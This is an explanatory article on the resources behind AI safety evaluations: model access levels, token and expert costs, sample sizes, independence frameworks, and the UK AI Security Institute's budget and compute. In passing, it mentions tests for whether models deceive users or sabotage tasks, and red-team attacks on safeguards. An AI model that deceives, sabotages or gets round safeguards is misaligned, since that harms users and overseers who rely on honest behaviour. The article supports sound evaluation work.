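# Who supplies compute and evaluation capacity for AI safety work

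## What an AI safety evaluation needs and who can provide it

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Developers, the companies that train and release models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), run many of these tests on their own models. Government institutes, nonprofits, universities and commercial firms run others, and are called third-party evaluators when they are separate from the developer. Much of the testing happens before a model's release, as pre-deployment evaluation, because a bad result can then still delay or prevent the release.

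*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes four kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability assessments test whether a model could help with large-scale harm, such as a chemical weapon or an automated cyberattack. Propensity assessments examine how the model behaves, such as whether it deceives its users or sabotages its task. In safeguard testing, evaluators attack the protections a developer has built around the model. Human uplift evaluations measure how much a model helps malicious people carry out real harmful tasks.

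An AI safety evaluation needs access to the model, compute (the processor time that running a model uses), software, skilled people, time and money. The bodies that decide which tests must happen, the requirement-setters, often have little of this themselves. They rely on capacity suppliers, and the supplier is frequently the company under test. For instance, developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and her co-authors point out that the Code also calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, which leaves developers a good deal of room to decide how much to give.

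### One test, step by step

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a University of Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), illustrates how much expertise an evaluation can require. Its example is a test of whether a new model would help a biology novice engineer a harmful pathogen.

The evaluator first needs access to the model. Before release the public can't use it, so the developer must set up an account for the evaluator, choose which unfinished version to share and decide whether its safety filters stay on. An evaluator needs the filters on to test what an ordinary user could get out of the model, and off to test what the model could do if the filters failed, and the developer has to agree to each version. This step takes very little compute, but it requires lawyers, security arrangements and the developer's goodwill.

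The next step, building the tasks, mainly requires people. Biologists turn a general worry into specific questions, and engineers write the software that puts those questions to the model and records the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes a free toolkit for this called Inspect. Some of the biology may be classified, which rules out most private organisations. Much of the labour goes into elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model has but does not show when first asked. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools, and wrap it in software that breaks a long job into stages. They find out what works by trying it on the model, so the people who build the test may need nearly the same access as the people who later run it.

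An evaluation's compute goes into the run itself. A multiple-choice question takes little compute, while a task that requires the model to work through dozens of steps with tools takes far more. Evaluators also repeat tasks because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. An uplift study also needs volunteers, some working with the model and some without.

Evaluators then have to score the answers. Software can score multiple-choice answers, but a free-form laboratory plan needs a biologist or a second AI model to judge it. The second model also uses compute, and a human has to check its judgments.

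Before drawing a conclusion about safety from a score, the evaluator must decide what level of performance would be dangerous, and whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the elicitation was poor. Thurnherr and colleagues note that this can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed, so interpretation is hard to hand to someone who wasn't involved in the earlier steps.

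Publishing an evaluation takes few resources, but evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement need permission. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes that evaluators disclose six things in their reports: who they are, the scope of the test, its methods, the resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Readers need to know what access the evaluators had to judge whether a test that found no problems was thorough enough to find any.

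### Why a closed model ties the evaluator to the developer's machines

A computer runs a model by loading its weights, the numbers that training produced, and doing arithmetic with them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through a chat product or an API, an online interface that lets a program send prompts and receive answers.

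A closed model runs only on machines that its developer controls or licenses, such as those of a partner cloud company, so every test of it depends on compute that the developer or its partner provides or sells. The evaluator may pay by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word, or may receive API credits, which give free or discounted use.

A bigger budget does not change this. A well-funded government institute can buy as many tokens as the developer will sell, but it cannot run the model through another supplier, and before release it cannot buy any tokens unless the developer has agreed to the test. The evaluator's own GPUs (the specialised chips on which AI models run) don't help much with the run either. They are useful for testing open-weight models, trying out a test on a freely available model before the real one arrives, running a judge model, and analysing results.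 A public scheme that hands out GPU-hours therefore helps research on open models much more than it helps anyone who wants to test an unreleased closed one.

Testing a model through its developer's API also reveals the prompts to the developer. The developer could then train on them, even by accident, which would make later scores less meaningful. According to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the technical report "Double Blind Evals" says that evaluators have to hand over their test questions in plain text unless the developer gives them the weights, which almost never happens. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the broader conflict between developers, who want to protect their models, and evaluators, who want to protect their unpublished test sets, and adds that existing methods protect the test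 sets particularly poorly.

Technical workarounds exist at pilot scale. The "Double Blind Evals" report describes a trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. The trial used hardware attestation, which lets a machine prove what software it is running, but it still required some trust in Google. The method keeps the evaluator's prompts private but does not give the evaluator a copy of the model to run at will.

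### Levels of access

Evaluators and developers have no agreed scale of access, though several proposals resemble one another. Hurel and her co-authors use three levels.

With black-box access, the lowest level, the evaluator sends inputs, reads outputs and receives basic documentation. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token or its raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers). It can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the evaluator's own data. This is a good way to find out whether safety training has removed an ability or only hidden it. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and alter the weights and internal activations, and read the training data and the developer's design documents and internal test results.

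Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can misidentify what caused an answer. That seems right for questions about hidden goals or deception, where the model's outward behaviour may be misleading. It is less clearly right for testing whether a model can write working attack code, because a success is visible in the output. If the model fails, however, the evaluator can't be sure it lacks the ability, because better elicitation might have led it to succeed.

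Deeper access also increases the risk of theft or tampering, which is the reason developers give for restricting it. The concern is hard to dismiss, because developers cannot recall stolen weights. Hurel and her co-authors devote most of their report, published by the London defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, to managing the risk. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in a cautious reading of these dangers, but the workshops behind the report included evaluators as well as companies.

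Even with complete access to a model, outside assessors cannot learn from testing it whether the developer's staff follow safety procedures, or whether monitoring works on the systems employees use every day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore proposes that assessors work within the developer, with access to its live internal systems. Most third-party evaluations so far have not been done this way.

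### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

An evaluator can have full control over the questions it studies without any control over the compute it needs to answer them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework built around this gap, called PAAI (Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence).

Power over an evaluation consists of design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and how to interpret the results. Adan and colleagues divide it further into framework authority, which is the power to set a test's definitions of harm, metrics and scoring, and the much smaller content authority, which is the power to contribute some tasks or a language. Infrastructure authority is control of the compute, data, funding and model access the evaluation depends on.

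Access, in this framework, covers who is eligible, for how long, whether the supplier will renew, and whether the evaluator runs the model or works on answers that someone else collected. Adequacy concerns whether the test is rigorous enough and fits the setting it is supposed to inform. Independence means the evaluator can choose targets without a supplier's approval, publish freely, keep testing as new models come out, and test aggressively without risking future access.

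Crossing the two parts of Power gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls what it runs on | The evaluator's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, fully or in part | Can run its own tests, within limits of money and staff |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody yet | Has a design but cannot run or sustain it alone |
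| Extractive collaboration | Others, at least in part | Others | Supplies data, labour or some tasks to other people's work |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | Runs tests that others wrote |

More money helps an evaluator in constrained independence, but it does little for one in extractive collaboration if it comes on the same terms as before.

In their framework, Adan and colleagues code infrastructure authority as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls the resources for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw them at will. A philanthropic grant meets this test, while API credits meet it only in part. The rule is sensible for a single project but generous over a longer period, because a donor that cannot take a grant back can still decline to renew it. Adan and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly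 true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

For a single evaluation, the nearest thing to a common standard is AEF-1. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organisations set up in December 2025 to coordinate on standards, and staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, contributed to it. As Adan and colleagues restate it, the standard has four minimum conditions:

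- Access: the evaluator can put open-ended queries to the model and ideally can examine its internals.
- Resources: there is enough compute to explore and to revise the tests along the way, and enough time to be thorough.
- Analytic autonomy: the evaluator decides on scope and methods and on how to present the results.
- Transparency: the evaluator is open about its methods.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that the standard covers contingent compensation (pay that depends on the outcome) and recusal (evaluators with a conflict of interest standing aside).

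These conditions describe a sound evaluation but do not oblige anyone to supply the compute or access it needs. Adan and colleagues also object that most of the organisations that drafted such standards already had the necessary infrastructure, so everyone else may be unable to meet the minimum.

### Four ways to get an evaluation built

Governments that want a particular test have some choice about who writes it. Thurnherr and colleagues set out four routes.

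A government institute can develop the test itself. This suits work with classified information and gives the most independence from companies, but it is expensive and doesn't build a wider supply of evaluators. The institute can also develop the test jointly with contractors, which adds specialist knowledge but requires coordination. A funder can instead give grants to outside groups and let them work alone. Several groups can then try different approaches and replicate one another's results, though the funder has less control over quality. Finally, AI developers can write the tests. They have the expertise and model access, and this costs the public little, but developers stand to gain from a favourable result.

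According to the memo, a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons belongs with government, because it may need classified data and deep model access. For a test of whether a model helps with unclassified biology, the memo favours grants to several outside groups, possibly along with a requirement that developers produce tests others can verify.

Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Thurnherr and colleagues note that a firm that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy, and their grant route allows AI companies to be the funders. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator in or hires one. The Oxford routes also give an evaluator authority only over the evaluation's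 design. If the model is closed, a government institute that writes every question in-house still has to send those questions to the developer's machines.

### Who runs and funds the evaluations that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, is the best available count of who does the testing. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. It then links each evaluation to the organisation that carried it out and to the funders behind it.

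Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, which leaves roughly 166 for everybody else. The same outside evaluators recur across several developers' cards, and in some cases a developer funds the evaluator that helps to test its models. The same few philanthropic, corporate and government funders also recur among the evaluators' backers, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) fits this pattern. It surveyed the main third-party organisations and found a young field, located entirely in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which each group has its speciality, such as deception at Apollo Research or biological risk at SecureBio. If one of the few funders withdrew, a type of testing could lose its main outside practitioner.

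The 68 per cent is a share of citations, so a quick benchmark and a month of experts attacking a model's safeguards may each count once. It also covers only the tests that developers choose to report. The balance looks different for social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 third-party sources and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

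The larger limit is that the mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. A test that no system card mentions is missing from the 519, and free compute provided under a private agreement can appear on such a map only if one of the parties discloses it.

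## What one evaluation costs in tokens, tests and expert time

How much an evaluator needs from its suppliers depends on what its tests cost to run, and that varies enormously. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that on one public leaderboard the dearest benchmark run costs about ten thousand times as much as the cheapest. The part of the bill that goes to the model's supplier is a product of four numbers:

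running cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Developers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads, so an evaluator calculates the two costs separately and adds them. Test environments (such as the simulated networks or code repositories in which the model acts), expert graders and staff cost extra. So does a human baseline, in which people attempt the same tasks for comparison with the model.

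A hypothetical test has 100 tasks, and the model attempts each one 10 times. In each attempt it reads 5 million tokens at $4 per million and writes 0.5 million at $20 per million. Reading costs $20 and writing $10, so one attempt costs $30 and all 1,000 cost $30,000. The model reads much more than it writes because an AI agent, a model that works through a task in steps using tools, typically rereads the history of its work at each step.

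The choice of model can change this total more than a hundredfold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2025 prices per million input and output tokens of $15 and $75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and $0.10 and $0.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At those prices, the same thousand attempts would cost $112,500 with Claude and $700 with Gemini. Safety evaluators can rarely choose the cheaper model, because the one that needs testing is usually the newest.

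### Why ten attempts may not be enough

An evaluation's cost rises with the number of attempts at each task, so evaluators keep that number low. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and other evaluations commonly use five or ten attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts.

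Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from roughly 7 to 65 per cent. That difference would matter a great deal to an attacker who pays for every attempt. Twelve successes in 40 attempts would give the same 30 per cent with an interval of roughly 17 to 47 per cent. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving its width takes four times as many attempts and costs four times as much.

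Running only a few attempts also makes it hard to compare models. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The interval for 6 of 10 runs from about 26 to 88 per cent and overlaps most of the interval for 3 of 10, so those counts alone don't show that the newer version was better. AISI had stronger evidence from a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed before. Counting the steps a model completes also gets more information from each expensive attempt than recording a pass or fail. The original Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the first attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

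One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but failures are much less informative. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of up to about 31 per cent, so testers could miss the ability before release.

Extra attempts don't make up for a shortage of tasks, either. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper end was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times under the previous version of the test, partly because METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

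### What recent tests cost to run

Kapoor and colleagues published the full cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which is at the low end for evaluations. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each, and averaged some 115,000 tokens. By the time *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) analysed the data, further runs had brought the total on eight of the benchmarks to about $46,000. Testing one agent on all eight cost a median of roughly $800.

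None of this includes the labour of about thirty authors. Before the project built common software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. Running the attempts one after another could take weeks, so the team wrote a system that spread them across hundreds of rented machines and cut the time to hours. After finding that one agent's software had leaked data from the test, the team also had to discard some results it had paid for.

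FrontierMath Erdős is at the other end of the range. It is a set of 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures that Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released in September 2026. It tests mathematical ability, not danger, but it shows how expensive an evaluation can become when the tasks are very hard. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 or 72 hours of working time, whichever runs out first. Of the five models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any, with 2 of the 68. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that this model's benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. Further attempts with larger budgets brought the number solved to five and the total compute cost of all attempts to over $220,000.

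Costs varied widely even for the same problem. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, which cost from $47 to $271 each. It disproved another in two of four attempts, and the two successes cost $405 and $1,384.

Even the people running the test had trouble budgeting for it. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so their software calculated its spending from an older model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that stopped at "$300" had used $545 to $572. They later corrected the scores, but at the real prices the benchmark run probably cost closer to $37,000 than $20,000.

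For cyber tests, evaluators more often publish a token limit. In the AISI-led study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran five attempts per task under each set of conditions, with the following limits on each attempt.

| Test | Subject | Tasks | Token limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 5 million |
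| HealthBench | Medicine | 100 | 10 million |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 30 million |
| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | Short hacking exercises | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Simulated network attack | 1 | 100 million |

These limits are far above normal practice. The usual published budget is about 64,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam and a million for FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on several of the tests kept rising well past the usual budgets, and that newer models generally scored higher with a large budget. A low score may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens. On HealthBench, however, every model's score levelled off early, so a bigger budget doesn't always help.

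In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. That is much less than the list prices in the worked example would imply, probably because many attempts ended early and because developers often discount input the model has already processed. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests with AISI, paid under $1 for easy tasks and close to $100 for a few of the hardest.

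Irregular suggests choosing the token budget by cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget, almost nothing succeeds and the cost per success is very high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating what an attack would cost an attacker. It is a worse choice for measuring the most a model can do, because AISI found that about 8 per cent of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

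### Human baselines, graders and secrets

Developers cover most of METR's token bill by giving it free access, but METR is also short of measured human completion times, which tokens can't provide. It has measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and uses estimates for the other 26.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR has assumed a rate of $150 an hour for expert work. At that rate, having three experts each spend eight hours on each of the 26 remaining tasks would cost $93,600, about three times the token bill in the worked example. This rough figure is probably too low, since some tasks take longer than eight hours and some experts would fail.

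Failures affect the measurements as well as the budget. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, notes that METR averaged the times of only the successful human attempts. People had a reason to drop tasks when they were stuck, and METR mostly cut them off at eight hours, so the averages are probably too low for hard tasks. The contributor trusts the estimated times even less. Nobody completed the contributor's own task under METR's conditions, so the estimate rested mainly on the hours a paid playtester reported. Both the playtester and the contributor earned more if that number was higher. The contributor doesn't allege cheating, but a funder would not want to rely on that arrangement for long.

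The cost of paying people also influences which tasks evaluators build. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's explanation that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive. Real attacks and engineering often do penalize single mistakes, so a model's score on METR's tasks may overstate its performance in practice.

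Grading can be just as labour-intensive. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tested AI systems on unpublished mathematical results. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees to each, and the organisers would need to repeat that work for every new system. FrontierMath Erdős avoids the problem by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. However, the model then has the extra work of translating its argument into Lean. One 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean code when others formalised it.

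Epoch AI says the main cost of its separate collection of open problems is paying mathematicians to write the problems and the programs that check solutions. Epoch sells access to those programs to help cover this cost, and OpenAI has been the only buyer. Philanthropy pays for some of the human work on other evaluations. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant, partly for a tournament to measure how human mathematicians perform. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals for new evaluations in 2025 and expected typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. Those sums are much larger than most of the token bills above, which suggests that building a test usually costs more than running it once.

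Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the cost of building tests will keep climbing. A test question can distinguish between strong models only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. It stops being informative once every model answers it correctly or its answer leaks into training data. Replacements have to be harder, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that a question's cost rises faster and faster with its difficulty. This assumption isn't evidence, but it fits what Epoch says about mathematicians.

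Some test material is also expensive because criminals and governments want it. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws, called zero-days, on the market where hackers sell them. One costs $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the rival bidders. Ten would cost 17 to 33 times as much as the thousand attempts in the worked example.

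### Days to test, through a shared connection

Canal's figures come from Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single API endpoint with other testers, and the developer caps its traffic. They soon reach the cap and can't run large tests in the time they have. Most of the testers are unnamed, so it is hard to know how widespread the problem is.

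Sharing an endpoint's token limit can make an evaluation take much longer. The thousand attempts in the worked example use 5.5 billion tokens. If the endpoint accepts a million tokens a minute, one evaluator with sole use of it would need just under four days, but four evaluators sharing it equally would each need more than fifteen. If one of the four had only five days, it would have to cut the test by about two-thirds by dropping tasks, making fewer attempts or setting lower token limits. Each of these makes the result less reliable in one of the ways described above.

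Short testing periods are a bigger problem when tasks are long. Evaluators can run many attempts in parallel if the developer permits the traffic, but they can't shorten a single attempt. A 72-hour attempt at an Erdős problem would take up most of a five-day testing period, leaving too little time to fix a fault in the setup and repeat the attempt.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seemed to him to result from companies granting access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". I see the benchmarks differently, because they would still be expensive if evaluators had a legal right of access.

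### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

Token prices for a given level of ability tend to fall, so repeating an old test on an old model gets cheaper. But evaluators mostly want to test new models, which may cost more per token (GPT-6 Astra's prices are about double those of GPT-5.6 Sol) and use more tokens. This happened when reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, first appeared. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and around $2,400 testing more than 80 non-reasoning models.

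Tasks that would take a person longer need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rule of thumb for cyber and software tasks: thousands of tokens if the task takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. AISI also fitted a curve in which the tokens needed multiply by about 1.6 to 2 each time the human time doubles. The rule of thumb implies faster growth than the curve does, so neither is good enough for an exact budget.

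AISI had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. If evaluators lengthen their tasks at that pace, the tokens used per attempt grow by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year on the gentler curve, and up to about 6. Token prices would have to fall by the same factor to keep the bill level. In the worked example, replacing the tasks with week-long ones that use a billion tokens per attempt would raise the total from $30,000 to about $5.5 million.

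Human work also costs more as tasks get longer, and it starts out more expensive than tokens. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the edge of their ability for roughly 3 per cent of what a human would cost, and that this share has not grown as the tasks got longer. At that rate, ten model attempts cost 30 per cent as much as one human attempt, so a baseline from three people costs ten times as much as testing one model with ten attempts. An evaluator pays for the baseline once but for tokens with every new model, so total spending on tokens would match the cost of the baseline after about ten models, if the task was still hard enough to be worth using by then.

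Falling token prices can make short tests cheaper to run, but baselines and expert grading still cost whatever experts charge for their time. Cheaper tokens also create a problem. An evaluator with a $30 limit may conclude that a model lacks an ability that appears only after $1,000 of tokens, and after a few price cuts many more people can afford to use that ability. This is part of the tension Cottier describes in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, where evaluations are getting more expensive while advanced AI is getting cheaper. AISI is trying to work out the smallest budget at which a test is still informative, and whether cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones.

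## The UK AI Security Institute: a government evaluator with its own budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays for its staff, tests and computing with public money, so it doesn't depend on developers for funding. However, it needs their agreement to test unreleased closed models.

### From taskforce to the Cabinet Office

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million from the government. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave two main reasons for the government to evaluate AI systems itself: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

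In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the institute its present name. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the institute's parent department, announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. AISI would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, but he had publicly ruled out two subjects, which a minister can do in a speech and developers cannot.

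Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

### The budget to 2030

AISI was allocated about £66 million for the financial year April 2025 to March 2026. Press accounts, such as Mint's *AI oversight*, often report this as its annual budget. For the following four years, DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year, £240 million in total, to keep current operations going. The plan therefore cut the cash budget by 9 per cent and then held it flat while prices rose.

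The government has since promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the chancellor included the money in his Budget. The Treasury did not say what period it covers. Spread evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, it would raise AISI's yearly budget from £60 million to about £100 million. The US counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story. That ratio fits the £60 million figure, which excludes the new money.

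Even this budget would not cover the most expensive kind of test for every new model. The hypothetical evaluation with week-long tasks would cost about $5.5 million per model (£4.1 million at $1.33 to the pound), or 7 per cent of a £60 million annual budget. AISI could afford a few of these a year, but ten would use over two-thirds of the budget. It had tested more than 30 models by the time DSIT (2026) published its annual report in July.

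A plan that runs to 2030 gives AISI a longer horizon than most grants would. No developer can cancel the plan, but the government can. DSIT described its figures as a guide and kept the freedom to move money away from programmes that don't deliver. Ministers created AISI inside a department, without an Act of Parliament, so a later government could shrink or close it without passing a law. The department that drew up the four-year plan ceased to exist less than nine months after publishing it.

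### Staff and pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. The rest work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. The director earns between £100,000 and £162,500 and leads the institute jointly with a chief research officer, who is responsible for the science.

Technical staff at the AI Security Institute receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". According to the institute's *Careers* page, the allowance is ordinary pay, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base salary. On a hypothetical package of £120,000 split evenly between the two, the contribution would be about £17,400, half what it would be if the whole package were base salary. The allowance therefore lets the institute offer higher pay without a proportional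 rise in its pension costs.

Mint reports that many of the technical staff took a pay cut to join. AISI offers them early access to unreleased models, plenty of compute and freedom from product deadlines, a combination academics can't easily get elsewhere. People who work at a developer already have the model access and compute, and AISI's budget is tiny compared with what those companies can spend on staff. AISI's careers page quotes praise from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, whom it lists as its former chief scientist and former research director.

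AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but security clearance is harder to arrange. Standard clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but a researcher who has just arrived from California could not soon work on the most secret material. Only some of AISI's staff can therefore use the government's special advantage, its classified knowledge.

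### Test software and supercomputers

AISI owns the software and environments it tests with. It wrote the Inspect toolkit for its own evaluations and then released it as open source. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Inspect handles prompts, multi-turn conversations, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and grading by another model. Other evaluators can keep using their copies even if AISI's budget is cut. AISI also has its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack, including the one that Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts. It also periodically tests publicly available models so that it can compare a new model's scores with earlier ones.

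For heavy computing, AISI can use the AI Research Resource, a national service for researchers and companies. Its two supercomputers are Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promised to guarantee "dedicated compute access" for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. Neither the ten-point plan containing this promise nor the service's official page, *AI Research Resource* (2025), gives a number of GPU-hours or a percentage, so any percentage quoted second-hand is unconfirmed until it can be traced to a government document.

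Even a small share of Isambard-AI's time would be useful to AISI. The machine has 5,444 GPUs, according to the government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025), so it could supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours in a year of uninterrupted running, and 1 per cent of that is roughly 477,000 hours. But AISI has to compete with other users. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes allocations of up to a million hours, about 2 per cent of a year's capacity, for each start-up that the Sovereign AI Unit supports. The government plans to expand the whole AI Research Resource (AIRR) twentyfold by 2030, which should ease the competition if it happens.

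The roadmap says only that the government's core AI functions should have the capacity they need, and does not limit AISI's compute to particular projects. In practice, AISI can use the supercomputers for open-weight models and its own experiments, but not for closed models such as Claude or Gemini.

AISI also no longer shares a department with UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder and a partner in the AI Research Resource supercomputers. Computer Weekly reported that the July reorganisation moved UK Research and Innovation to the new business department and AISI to the Cabinet Office. If the two disagree over computing time, they no longer have one secretary of state to settle it.

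### Grants to outside researchers

AISI also supplies capacity to others through its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. By June 2026, the project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, an average of about £450,000 per team.

Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a smaller programme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size. The fund covers misuse, the protection of critical systems from failure, and human oversight of AI systems that act on their own.

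These grants let researchers who don't work for AI developers try ideas that AISI has no time to pursue. However, the grants can fund staff more easily than they can secure access to models. A university team with £200,000 still needs a developer's permission to study an unreleased closed model.

The largest recent gift of model credits went to another part of government, a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide it with up to £200 million in credits, which at face value is more than the £120 million AISI gained in the same package. AISI doesn't receive the credits, but the government that employs its testers will benefit from two of the companies they test. No evidence has emerged that the gift affects AISI's findings, but it could make ministers slower to quarrel with either company over access.

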